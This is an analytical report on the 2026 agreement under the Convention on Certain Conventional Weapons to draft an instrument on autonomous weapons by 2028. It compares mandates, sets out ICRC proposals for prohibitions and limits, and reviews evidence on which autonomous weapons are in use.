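According to 日本時事新聞, the instrument is to set out in concrete terms which principles and requirements of international humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons, and how states should put them into practice. Løvold's complaint that it has "no clear content" is therefore a little too harsh. The group is to examine how existing law applies, which measures would help governments comply, and whether the law needs codifying (writing down what states already accept as custom) and developing (adding to it).

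Most of this suits governments that want to explain existing law rather than extend it. The only clear basis for new rules is the question of whether the law needs developing, which states have agreed to consider but have not settled. Russia has said for years that existing law is sufficient, and if it maintains that position, the consensus rule would allow it to keep new obligations out of the text. The focus on humanitarian law also makes it harder to include human rights law or ethical considerations, which several delegations and campaigners had wanted to keep in the September text.

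The conference formally endorsed the elements that the group had agreed in September and made them the basis of the instrument. The elements now have the approval of the states parties as well as the group that wrote them, which gives them a higher standing but does not make them binding. Delegations may still propose additions, such as restoring the deleted prohibition on weapons with unpredictable effects, but any addition needs everyone's agreement. A delegation that wants to remove agreed wording has to explain why it accepted that wording twice in three months.

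Turkey said in September that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. In November it let states use that work as the basis for an instrument that might be binding. These positions are consistent only while states have not decided whether the instrument will be binding, which could be awkward for Turkey.

The last important clause requires the group's report to include a recommendation on the instrument's legal nature and form. "Nature" means whether the text is binding, and "form" means what kind of document it is, such as a protocol, a declaration or a set of guidelines. The recommendation must address whether the states parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol.

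This is probably the most useful clause for supporters of a treaty. Since 2022, the United States has argued that states should agree on rules before deciding whether to make them binding, which left that decision without a deadline. States must now take up the question by 2028. If they remain divided, the group could record both views, recommend more talks or fail to adopt a report.

Some governments that want rules on autonomous weapons may share the United States' and Russia's doubts about a treaty. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding provisions, and stressed that countries with advanced technology needed to take part. Japan may have changed its position since then.

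### Three mandates compared

The table compares the new mandate with the two main earlier ones. The 2021 wording is from Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots military powers stymie ban* (2021) and the 2023 wording from UNODA.

| | 2021 mandate | 2023 mandate | 2026 mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the group does | "consider proposals and elaborate" | "consider and formulate" | "elaborate" |
| What it produces | "possible measures" | "a set of elements of an instrument" and "other possible measures" | "an instrument" |
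| Legal form | Left open | Left open ("without prejudging its nature") | Left open, but the group must make a recommendation |
| Decisions | By consensus | By consensus | By consensus |
| Period | 2022 | 2024 to 2026 | 2027 and 2028 |
| Meeting days | 10 | 10 a year, 30 in total | 10 a year, 20 in total |

Delegates spent the last hours of the conference on the verb "elaborate". The group was already supposed to "elaborate" something in 2022, and it ended that year with almost nothing in writing. It still decides by consensus and meets for ten days a year.

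The agreement changes what the group has to produce. When its task was to consider possible measures, the group could simply list ideas from different governments. The elements it was later asked for had to be common provisions, but the group could leave gaps between them and did not have to say what kind of document they would belong to. An instrument has to work as a whole, so it needs a statement of purpose, consistent provisions, and some indication of what a government commits to by accepting it. If it is to be a protocol, it will also need to fit the convention's rules on consent and amendment.

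Drafters will find it hard to postpone the question of legal form until 2028, whatever the mandate allows, because the way they write the text will show something about the kind of document they expect. Treaties normally use "shall" for obligations, while voluntary texts use "should", and some delegations objected to "shall" in September for that reason. The drafters could put both verbs in brackets, or follow the September elements and use "must" only for duties that states already have. They could also write separate binding and non-binding parts, as Norway and Switzerland have suggested.

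The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward". It goes further than the 2023 mandate because the group now has to write the instrument itself, not just prepare elements of it. The ICRC compared it with what most states had asked for and regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", as Jurist reported. The governments that would have to accept limits on their weapons have still not agreed to negotiate any.

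### Thöni's description of the task

Thöni, the conference president, described the coming work in more ambitious terms than the mandate does. He told AFP that the group would have to work out "which weapons can be forbidden according to international humanitarian law" and what rules states can set for the others, as The New Indian Express reported. This is the two-tier approach, but the words "prohibitions and restrictions" had reportedly been removed from the text an hour or two before delegates adopted it.

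Thöni's reading has some support in the rest of the mandate. If the group examines how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, it will have to consider whether some of them can ever comply, and armies cannot lawfully use a weapon that can't. The CCW's full title also refers to "Prohibitions or Restrictions" on the use of certain weapons, so it would be odd to argue that an instrument under the convention cannot contain any.

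A government that dislikes a proposed ban could still reply that states considered mentioning prohibitions and decided against it. It would have difficulty proving this because the talks were held in private, but it could withhold its consent without proof. Thöni's description matters because he presided over the compromise, but other governments did not have to endorse his account when they accepted the text.

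His phrase "can be forbidden according to international humanitarian law" is also ambiguous. It could refer to weapons that the law already forbids, in which case the group would be writing a kind of official commentary. That might help military lawyers decide whether to approve a new weapon, but it would not make any lawful weapon unlawful. Or the phrase could refer to weapons that states would be justified in banning for the first time, because of what humanitarian law is meant to protect. Most supporters of a treaty want this second kind of prohibition. Russia has said it sees no convincing case for it, and the mandate does not settle which kind the group should write.

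### Twenty days in two years

The expert group will meet in Geneva for ten days a year. The conference set the dates for 2027 and the main deadline for 2028:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1–5 March 2027 | First session of the expert group |
| 30 August–3 September 2027 | Second session |
| 10–12 November 2027 | Annual meeting of the states parties, where the group's chair reports on progress |
| 2028 | Ten more days of sessions |
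| 2028 annual meeting | The group submits its report, with the recommendation on legal form |

The 2027 annual meeting will probably set the dates of the 2028 sessions, since such meetings normally handle the group's calendar and budget. The chair only has to brief that meeting on progress, so states do not need to agree on an interim text. This removes one opportunity for a veto, but it also means that delegations do not have to reveal their positions before 2028.

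The main rival proposals would all have given the group more than twenty days. The seven states that wanted a protocol within a year had asked for twenty-five days, and Schialer for thirty over two years, as Løvold reported. The United States proposed only ten days a year in its November paper, though it had asked for more sessions in September. But it did not expect a first version until the end of 2029, which would have given the group thirty days to write it. The American mandate would then have continued until the Review Conference of 2031. In effect, the compromise combined Schialer's deadline with the American proposal of ten days a year.

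The expert group needed thirty days to write the elements, and it dropped several of the hardest provisions on the last day. It now has twenty days to turn the elements into a complete instrument and decide what kind of instrument it will be. That leaves little room for a slow start, even though the group no longer has to argue about the basic description of an autonomous weapon and a good chair can get a lot done in informal consultations between sessions.

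Cost does not seem to be the reason for the small number of days. 日本時事新聞 reports an estimate of $348,700 for ten days of meetings, or about $35,000 a day. At that rate, Schialer's five extra days a year would have cost around $175,000, a modest sum split among 128 countries. The conference also decided to add a full-time position to the Implementation Support Unit, the convention's small secretariat, because it expected more work.

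Unpaid dues could still disrupt meetings. In 2017 the group lost its first scheduled session because several states had not paid. Human Rights Watch noted in 2021 that even the ten days planned for 2022 depended on available funding.

Procedure is probably a greater risk. States never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure for the Review Conference, and the final document does not record who objected or why. They could still adopt the mandate because nobody opposed it, but they did not settle the dispute over observers. The expert group must adopt its own agenda in March. When Russia held up the March 2022 session, delegates argued for two days before agreeing to meet informally. A similar delay in 2027 would take up a tenth of the group's time for the instrument.

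### From a draft to binding law

Even if the group finishes on time and recommends a protocol, governments will have to take several more steps before it binds anyone.

| Step | Who decides | Can one state stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the draft and recommend a protocol | The expert group, by consensus | Yes |
| Adopt the protocol | The states parties, by consensus | Yes |
| Consent to the protocol | Each government for itself | No, it can only stay out |
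| Entry into force | Automatic, six months after the twentieth consent | No |

The first two decisions involve mostly the same governments, but the second veto is the decisive one because the group's recommendation does not bind the states parties. If the group completed a text but could not agree on its form, the annual meeting could in theory still adopt it as a protocol. A government that had let a recommendation through could also change its mind before adoption, perhaps after an election or during a war. Løvold warns that the adoption of a binding protocol remains "vulnerable to further delaying tactics at a future CCW meeting". An objector could delay adoption without rejecting the protocol, by saying that the text needed another year.

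The states parties could adopt the text at their 2028 annual meeting, as they adopted Protocol V at their 2003 meeting, or at a later meeting or conference. They would also need consensus to give the group more time. If they neither adopted the text nor extended the mandate, work on autonomous weapons in the CCW would stop, as it nearly did in November 2026.

Once states had adopted a protocol, no country could veto it, so the United States and Russia could not stop it from taking effect for the first twenty countries that consented. For a country that consented later, the protocol would take effect six months after that country gave notice of its consent. A country outside the CCW would first have to join the convention.

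A non-binding instrument would skip the last two steps, which would save time after adoption. It would still need consensus, so its adoption would be no more certain than that of a binding one.

If states adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons in late 2028 and twenty of them consented to it almost immediately, it could enter into force in mid-2029. But the protocol on blinding lasers, adopted in October 1995, took two years and nine months to enter into force, and Protocol V, adopted in November 2003, took almost three years. At that pace, the new protocol would first bind states in the second half of 2031, the year of the next Review Conference.

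## 2027 to 2028: which weapons to prohibit and which to regulate

The expert group has to decide what a protocol would prohibit before any government can consent to it. The elements agreed in September 2026 rule out autonomous weapons that no army could use lawfully and set conditions for the rest. They do not settle whether a particular weapon, such as a drone that hunts infantry, would be prohibited or regulated. Delegates can draw the line between the two categories in two ways, and their choice will largely determine whether an instrument changes what armies may build and use.

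### Existing prohibitions or new ones

Under the narrower approach, states would prohibit only what humanitarian law already forbids. The most relevant rule bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning users cannot direct them at a specific military target or limit their effects as the law requires. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that whether a weapon is indiscriminate by nature depends on how armies would normally use it. A rifle does not qualify just because a soldier could fire it into a crowd, but an autonomous weapon that attacked every moving vehicle would, at least if its makers intended it for roads that civilians use. All other autonomous weapons would stay legal, and commanders would have to avoid unlawful attacks with them, as they do with artillery.

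The broader approach also bans weapons that an army could sometimes use lawfully, as states did with anti-personnel mines. A fenced and guarded minefield far from any village may not break any general rule of humanitarian law, but in 1997 most states decided that the mines did too much harm in practice and banned them altogether.

The narrower approach has a better chance of consensus, because Russia and Turkey have resisted new obligations. It also holds autonomous weapons to the same standard as other weapons, so a commander could still choose one when it would put fewer civilians at risk. Its main weakness is that governments interpret the existing rules differently. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that many of these differences are older than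 autonomous weapons, which merely amplify them. The ICRC gives the example of the white flag, which the United States and Canada regard as a request to talk but France and Belgium regard as a surrender. If a treaty only required states to follow existing law, Canadian and French engineers could program the same weapon to react differently to the same gesture.

Supporters of new bans also argue that the core rules date from a time when only people could decide whom to attack. The ICRC says clear prohibitions would also spare manufacturers costly redesigns and reduce their legal risks. But banning a whole class of weapons would prevent their use even in cases where they would do less harm than the alternatives.

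Some proposed bans would prohibit less than they seem to. In 2023, according to Persi Paoli and colleagues, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a ban on autonomous weapons that operate without human control or oversight and that cannot be used lawfully. Read literally, this would prohibit nothing that is now lawful, because the ban covers only weapons that meet both conditions, and the second condition already makes them unlawful.

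### What the Red Cross proposed

The most detailed proposal for broader limits comes from the ICRC. In August 2026, before the expert group's last session, it submitted a working paper with two additions to the draft elements. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and the other would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. The ICRC also asked delegates to keep the draft's requirement that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, but they removed it in September. Neither addition seems to be in the adopted report, so supporters would have to propose all three provisions in 2027.

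Together with the ICRC's longer position paper, these proposals amount to the following rules:

- Prohibit autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.
- Prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people.
- Restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature, and limit the area, the duration and the number of attacks.
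- Allow their use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- Ensure as far as feasible that a person can supervise the weapon, intervene and deactivate it. Otherwise, it must be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

The ICRC wants to ban only some autonomous weapons. It considers most of these rules to follow from existing law but says some must go further. The boundary between the two approaches is therefore less clear than it appears in the diplomatic argument. A government could accept the first prohibition as a clarification of existing law and still reject the second as new law.

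### Weapons that users cannot understand, predict and explain

An autonomous weapon attacks when its sensors detect something that matches a target profile, such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of vehicle. Its user does not know in advance exactly what, when or where it will strike. The ICRC argues that a commander who also cannot foresee how the weapon will respond to its surroundings is in effect firing blind. It is particularly worried about software that keeps learning during an attack, and about swarms, whose members can together behave in ways nobody programmed.

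Some delegations replied in September that the law demands less. Singapore's delegate said that the legal standard "is prospective and not of perfect prediction", according to a United Nations transcript. The ICRC wants users to predict the effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", so the two sides may be fairly close on this point.

They are further apart on whether a weapon must be explainable. Image-recognition software may have a predictable error rate, identifying tanks correctly in 99 of 100 tests, even though its engineers cannot explain why it got the other one wrong. If the ban requires users to be able to do all three things, it could cover a weapon that uses this software even if the weapon made fewer mistakes than a tired gunner.

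The ICRC has not made entirely clear how broad the prohibition should be. In one passage of its position paper, it objects to weapons whose functioning can change after an attack starts. Few armies would object to giving those up, and the December 2025 draft already directed states to prevent such changes from significantly altering a mission. In its final recommendations, however, the ICRC lists weapons that "incorporate machine learning" in general as likely to be unpredictable, which could include most new weapons that recognise targets with a camera. Negotiators will probably have to choose the narrower meaning if they want armed forces to take the prohibition seriously.

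At the March 2026 session, some delegations also objected on principle to concepts such as human control, because existing humanitarian law does not contain those words. Pakistan answered that delegates should ask whether the safeguards can meet the challenges of this century (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). This is a good argument for new law, but it will not persuade a government that has agreed only to explain existing law.

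### Weapons that target people

The ban proposed in August would apply to weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and to weapons whose target profile represents people. It therefore depends on what sets off the attack. A weapon that recognises tanks would stay legal although it would usually kill the crew, while one that recognises a human body would be illegal even if it attacked only soldiers.

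The legal argument for this distinction is that a tank normally remains a military target for the whole war, whereas a person can become protected within seconds. It is unlawful to attack soldiers who are surrendering or who are too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. In an ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell for personal gain remains protected, while one who steals them to help the enemy does not. Both thefts would look the same to a sensor. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may also move much like one about to shoulder it and fire.

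Using large numbers of these weapons could also violate humanitarian law's ban on denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. If a commander released hundreds of drones that could not recognise a surrender, enemy soldiers might have no way to give up, whatever the commander intended.

The ICRC also has reasons that go beyond the battlefield. Police forces could acquire the weapons, although human rights law allows police to use lethal force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals could also obtain them. Many people consider it wrong in itself for a machine to select a human being to kill, and the ICRC cited ethics as one ground for the ban when it first recommended it in 2021 (reprinted in ICRC, 2022). In August 2026 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and Guterres called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral red line" that the world was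 close to crossing (Al-Monitor, 2026). These arguments may carry less weight in the expert group, whose new mandate focuses on humanitarian law.

The most obvious military objection is that older weapons cannot recognise a surrender either, and an artillery shell also kills the wounded soldier in the trench. The ICRC answers that a gunner applies force at a chosen place and time, using current information, while the user of an autonomous weapon leaves the exact place and time to the machine. This is convincing for a drone that searches a valley for six hours, but less so for one that flies for two minutes to a single trench its operator has just observed, because little is likely to change on the way.

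Opponents can also argue that the ban would hurt an army just when it most needed autonomy. Infantry are among the main targets of remotely piloted drones, and enemy jamming can cut the link to those drones. An army that had given up autonomous attacks on people would then have to either use artillery, which might do more damage to the surroundings, or expose its own soldiers. This concern is hard to dismiss for a country facing a larger enemy that has not accepted the ban.

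A third difficulty is distinguishing people from objects. A soldier on a motorcycle, for example, has a profile that is partly human and partly machine. The ICRC's other proposal would help, because a motorcycle is not military by nature and would therefore be off limits. But the moral argument is harder to reconcile with a line between people and objects, because four people in a tank are as human as one on foot and can also try to surrender. The distinction makes more sense as a way to reduce mistakes than as a judgment about which deaths are acceptable.

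Mines offer a precedent for treating people and vehicles differently. An anti-personnel mine is a very simple autonomous weapon, because its victim sets it off. States first tried to regulate these mines through the CCW, in 1980 and again in 1996, with rules on fencing, monitoring and how long the mines could remain active. In 1997 most of them concluded that this was not enough and banned anti-personnel mines in a separate treaty, which does not ban anti-vehicle mines.

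The same history suggests that delegates could compromise by allowing weapons that target people inside fenced and constantly monitored areas, such as the perimeter of a base, and prohibiting them everywhere else. The ICRC would probably object that states have tried this with mines and found it inadequate. It wants to act before these autonomous weapons spread. It also acknowledges that military powers have been reluctant to give up mines before their rivals do.

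Support for an outright ban predates the current drafts. Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (2023) named Austria and Palestine among those that had proposed one. But some supporters did not insist on a ban in September. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), a statement to the expert group, asked for one but said that such changes could wait for negotiations. That was reasonable if the aim was to save the draft, but it means delegates have yet to bargain seriously over the most contentious prohibition.

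### Limits on the remaining weapons

The ICRC wants the permitted weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets because of their use, location or intended purpose. A hotel is a military target while troops are staying there, and a bus is one while it carries soldiers to the front. Both may be civilian again an hour later, and a weapon launched in the meantime would not detect the change. The ICRC also gives the example of utility trucks, because soldiers and fleeing civilians may drive the same model.

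This would make autonomous weapons much less useful against an armed group that has no tanks and travels in pickup trucks. The ICRC would presumably accept this, since pickup trucks are the vehicles a weapon is most likely to confuse with civilian ones. A government fighting such a group may disagree, especially if its soldiers could lawfully attack the same trucks with a remotely piloted drone.

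The requirement that no civilians be present is stricter still, since the proportionality rule in existing law tolerates some civilian harm. Under the ICRC's rule, an army could bomb a radar beside a farmhouse but could not use an autonomous weapon against it. The ICRC argues that the user of an autonomous weapon cannot properly weigh harm against advantage without knowing where the strike will happen. That justifies a stricter rule, though perhaps not one that forbids using these weapons wherever civilians are present, whatever the target.

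The proposed limits on area, duration and scale give no figures, and the ICRC told delegates in September that the draft measures set no maximum area or time. Treaties can include numerical limits. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, for example, exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if each submunition can detect and engage a single target and can destroy and deactivate itself. A comparable rule for autonomous weapons might cap the number of attacks in one mission, but a single maximum area is unlikely to suit both the open ocean and a city.

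### Why the size of the area matters

A calculation with hypothetical figures shows how much a weapon's surroundings affect its accuracy. Suppose a weapon detects 95% of the military vehicles in its search area, wrongly flags 2% of the civilian ones, and attacks everything it flags.

| Search area | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Civilian share of targets |
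|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large area | 5 | 500 | 4.75 | 10 | 68% |
| Smaller area around the same military vehicles | 5 | 50 | 4.75 | 1 | 17% |
| Random tenth of the large area | 0.5 on average | 50 | 0.475 | 1 | 68% |

In the large area, about two-thirds of the targets are civilian, although the weapon classifies 98% of civilian vehicles correctly. Civilian vehicles outnumber military ones there by a hundred to one, so a 2% false alarm rate produces more false targets than real ones. With only 50 civilian vehicles in the area, the civilian share of targets falls to about a sixth. To get the same result in the large area, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate to 0.2%.

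The last row shows that a smaller area does not always make the weapon more selective. If the commander does not know where the military vehicles are and searches a tenth of the map, the weapon will find fewer military and civilian vehicles. The civilian share will stay the same, but the number of civilian vehicles hit will fall from ten to one. In this example, a limit on area always reduces the total harm, but it lowers the civilian share only when the commander has good information about where the enemy is.

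Operating for longer has a similar effect. If 50 civilian vehicles drove through the smaller area every hour, the weapon would encounter 500 in ten hours. Limiting the weapon to two attacks in the large area would reduce the number of civilian vehicles it hit to about 1.4 on average, but they would still make up two-thirds of its targets.

Humanitarian law sets no acceptable error rate, so the calculation cannot show which attacks are legal. But the ICRC regards an attack as indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. Even an attack limited to the smaller area would probably meet that description, because the weapon would have about a 64% chance of flagging at least one of the 50 civilian vehicles if its errors were independent. In a real war the errors might well be connected, for example because bad weather or an enemy decoy confused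 the sensors, and the test results would then be a poor guide to how the weapon would perform.

### Three weapons under both approaches

Some weapons would be treated much the same under either approach, but for others the choice determines whether they are prohibited or regulated. The table applies both approaches to a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, a munition like the Harpy that searches an area for radar signals, and a drone that selects people by their sensor profile.

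| Weapon | Only existing prohibitions | ICRC proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun against missiles | Lawful if the crew take precautions for civilian aircraft and boats | Permitted, with supervision and no civilians present |
| Radar-seeking munition | Lawful if the user can direct it at military radars and limit its effects | Permitted against military radars, with limits on area, time and number of attacks and no civilians present |
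| Drone that selects people | Lawful in some circumstances, if it can spare civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering | Prohibited everywhere |

The ship's gun is the easiest case. Navies have used such defences for years, the targets are plainly military, and a crew member can usually cancel an attack. The approaches lead to different results only in crowded waters. If negotiators applied the ICRC's condition about civilians strictly, a warship might have to switch off its gun in a busy strait, where an enemy could fire missiles from the shore. Almost no navy would agree to that, so the condition would need an exception for self-defence against missiles and shells.

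The disagreement over the radar munition is about where an army may use it. A mobile radar can move into a town after the munition is launched. Existing law requires the commander to consider that possibility beforehand, but allows some expected harm to civilians. The ICRC accepts that a commander may weigh this harm against the advantage of defeating a whole air-defence system, if the strikes on individual radars are part of one coordinated attack. But its proposed rules would prohibit the commander from sending the munition over an inhabited area at all. A munition that the crew could not call back would also need a reliable way to destroy or neutralise itself.

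The two approaches differ most over the drone. Its software might look for body heat, a human outline and an object shaped like a rifle. In a town, it could easily mistake a farmer with a tool for a fighter, and existing law would probably forbid its use there. A defender of the weapon would point instead to a trench line that all civilians left months ago. The risk of attacking a civilian there would be small, but the drone could still attack wounded or surrendering soldiers. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of violations.

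If the ICRC is right, the ban would rule out few lawful attacks. It would still make a practical difference, because armies would not have the weapons in stock. Under existing law alone, an army could buy the drones for use against empty trenches and later come under pressure to use them in a town.

### What human judgement and control could require

People can influence an autonomous weapon when they design it, when they activate it and while it is attacking. Governments disagree about how much people must do at each stage. The agreed phrase "control and human judgement" makes some of that disagreement harder to see.

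During design, engineers decide which sensor readings count as a target, known as the target profile. Human judgement at this stage could mean having military lawyers check the profile, testing the weapon in realistic conditions, and making the controls easy to understand. Designers also have to build in a way to deactivate the weapon, since a commander cannot add one later. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), users' functional understanding of a system is a key part of meaningful human control. An operator would have to know, for instance, that the sensor performs badly in fog, but would not need to read the code.

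When activating the weapon, the commander chooses the area, the time limit, the types of target and the maximum number of attacks. Under the ICRC's standard, the commander must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active. In the earlier example, the commander would have to find out how many civilian vehicles use the roads and whether the number is likely to rise during the mission.

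During the attack, a person could watch the weapon's sensors and stop it if a bus appeared next to the target. The ICRC (2019) once called supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate a weapon "absolute minimum requirements". It now accepts self-destruction or self-neutralisation where supervision is not feasible. In September it told delegates that humanitarian law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. This concession brought the ICRC closer to governments that want to use autonomous weapons beyond radio range.

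### Whether a person must approve each target

Requiring a person to approve every target would in effect ban the autonomous use of these weapons. This is one reason the expert group argued mostly about the ability to intervene, which sounds more modest but raises many of the same problems.

A phrase discussed in September would have required people to remain able to "give effect to" their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this implied constant human control, which contradicted the idea of autonomy and was impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Israel had opposed the older phrase "human judgement and control" for a similar reason, arguing that people could exercise judgement when designing a weapon, planning its mission and deciding to activate it, without supervising every stage.

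Other governments worried that judgement exercised so early would mean little. Bangladesh warned that human involvement must not become "merely remote or procedural", and wanted clear obligations instead of a list of measures that states could consider. Panama argued that human control is necessary for establishing who is legally responsible for a violation. Canada, by contrast, held that control could be direct or indirect and could come before or during an attack. It did not regard the listed measures as existing obligations, or think every weapon needed all of them. The ICRC insisted that all of them were necessary, even if the details varied.

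The United States and Russia would leave even more to national discretion. In March the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", Varella reported. This wording would emphasise the user's conduct and state of mind over whether the user can continue to affect the weapon. Russia would let each state choose its own form of control.

Part of the disagreement is about when an attack legally begins. If each strike is a new attack that begins when the weapon finds its target, someone should arguably assess that target at that moment. The ICRC agrees that each strike is a separate attack but argues that all of them begin when a person activates the weapon. It points out that the CCW's amended protocol on mines similarly applies several rules when soldiers lay a mine, not when it explodes. On this reading, the law does not require a person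 to approve each target, but the person who activates the weapon must consider every possible strike in advance.

The rules on precautions could still require human approval in some cases. A commander might have to choose a remotely piloted drone over an autonomous one if the army could feasibly use it against the same target and its operator could stop the attack when civilians appeared. Whether approval was required would depend on the time available, the state of the radio link and the risk to civilians. A ship's gun would not need approval to fire at each incoming missile, but a drone circling over a road for an hour might need it to attack each vehicle.

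Human approval is only useful if the operator can exercise real judgement. In the large search area of the earlier example, an operator who rejected nine out of ten wrongly flagged vehicles, and none of the military ones, would reduce the civilian share of targets from 68% to 17%. Cutting the software's false alarm rate to a tenth would have the same effect. But an operator who trusted the machine and approved everything would change nothing, and one with three seconds for each decision might not do much better. If negotiators decide to require human approval for some weapons, they will also have to specify how much time and information the operator must have.

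## What governs autonomous weapons until an instrument exists

No instrument can take effect before late 2028. Critics of the November agreement say this delay could let technology overtake diplomacy, Chronicle.lu reported. Whether they are right depends on which weapons armies already use, and on the law and policies that apply in the meantime.

### What is in use in 2026

The same report names Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East as places where the use of autonomous weapons has caused alarm, but it does not describe any of the weapons. The public evidence is much stronger for some of these places than for others.

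In Ukraine, drones now carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Most of these drones are not autonomous weapons. A strike with one small drone typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. Software routinely helps Ukrainian crews navigate and recognise targets, but people still decide whether to attack.

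The number of drones is a poor guide to how much armies have automated. In October 2025 Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type drones against Ukrainian cities, compared with 222 missiles. A basic Shahed flies to coordinates that its crew enter before launch, so it does not select a target.

The strongest candidate for a real autonomous weapon is the V2U, a Russian attack drone. Ukraine's military intelligence service said in 2025 that it could search for and select targets by itself, using a camera and an onboard computer. CSIS says in one passage that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", though Russia has come closest with the V2U, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Both statements could be true, because the first refers to a drone that receives only a goal, then plans its own route and chooses how to attack. That is a much higher standard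 than the definition that states agreed in September.

It is harder to establish how often a V2U has chosen its own target. Wreckage can show which computer a drone carried, but usually not whether someone picked the target before launch. The same problem affects reports that link autonomous weapons to civilian deaths in Ukraine.

There is no well-documented case of autonomous weapons being used in Sudan. Both sides use drones heavily, but the best-known models, such as the army's Iranian Mohajer-6, are remotely piloted. Some others may have undocumented autonomous functions.

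The most prominent case in the Middle East in 2026 involves software that advises people. The US military used Claude, a chatbot made by the American company Anthropic, to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, according to IANS's summary of a Washington Post article. *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a report by the Washington news outlet NOTUS, says Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks. The claims differ because an army need not strike every target it identifies.

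A thousand targets in a day is about one every minute and a half, which explains why critics doubt that the checks were thorough. But many people work on target lists at once, so the rate does not show how long anyone spent on each target. Early in the war the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that its data labelled as a military facility. NOTUS attributes the mistake to reportedly outdated data and does not say that Claude proposed the target. Still, human approval will not prevent such a mistake if the person relies on the same bad data as the software.

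The region also has weapons that select and engage targets themselves, mostly for defence. In January 2024 the American destroyer USS Gravely shot down a missile fired from Yemen with its Phalanx gun, which can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles automatically. Public accounts do not make clear whether a sailor approved that shot.

| Case | What the software did | What people decided | How strong the evidence is |
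|---|---|---|---|
| Small strike drones, Ukraine | Helped to navigate and recognise targets | Whether and what to attack | Strong for the general pattern |
| V2U, Ukraine | Reportedly found, selected and attacked targets | At least when and where to launch | Moderate for the capability, weak for its use |
| Drones in Sudan | No autonomous targeting documented | Remote crews control the best-known models | Weak either way |
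| Claude, Iran | Helped to identify targets | Whether to attack, according to the Pentagon | Press reports; little is public about the checks |
| Phalanx gun, Red Sea | Can detect, track and fire by itself | When to switch on automatic mode | Strong for the capability, unclear for the 2024 shot |

The critics do not yet have good evidence that weapons which search for their own targets are common. Their case about what could happen by 2028 is stronger. Jamming cuts the link between drones and their pilots, which gives both armies in Ukraine a strong reason to automate the decisions humans still make. Protecting soldiers is another motive. After Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the rescue of its two-person crew involved 155 aircraft, CSIS reports.

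Military organisations are also moving faster than the diplomats. On 30 November, nine days after the Geneva agreement, Pentagon officials set a deadline of 1 October 2027 for a new US Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial operating capability, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The deadline falls about six weeks before the expert group's chair makes a first progress report to the states parties. The command still needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if no law is passed. The budget request for the Pentagon's existing autonomous warfare group rose from $225 million to roughly $54 billion. Much of this effort concerns drones and robots in general and will not necessarily produce weapons that choose their own targets, although an army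 that has bought thousands of drones may be able to make them autonomous with a software update.

### Weapons reviews in practice

Humanitarian law, including its rules on sparing civilians, already applies to all autonomous weapons. Its most useful tool before a weapon is used in combat is the legal review that Additional Protocol I requires. More than 170 states have joined that protocol, but researchers usually count only about twenty with a formal review procedure. Others may review weapons without disclosing it, and some import nearly all their weapons and may rely on the seller's assurances.

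In a legal review, lawyers ask whether the law would forbid the weapon in its expected use, and they can attach conditions, such as keeping it away from towns. Even a careful review depends on test results, which may not show what the weapon would do when an enemy tries to deceive it. Governments seldom publish their reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether two countries that approved similar weapons asked the same questions.

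### The US directive

The United States has the most detailed public policy on autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The latest public version is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Its definition of an autonomous weapon is close to the one states agreed in September and expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

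The directive's basic requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", but it sets several more specific conditions. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request input from the operator. Developers must test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and know how to deactivate it.

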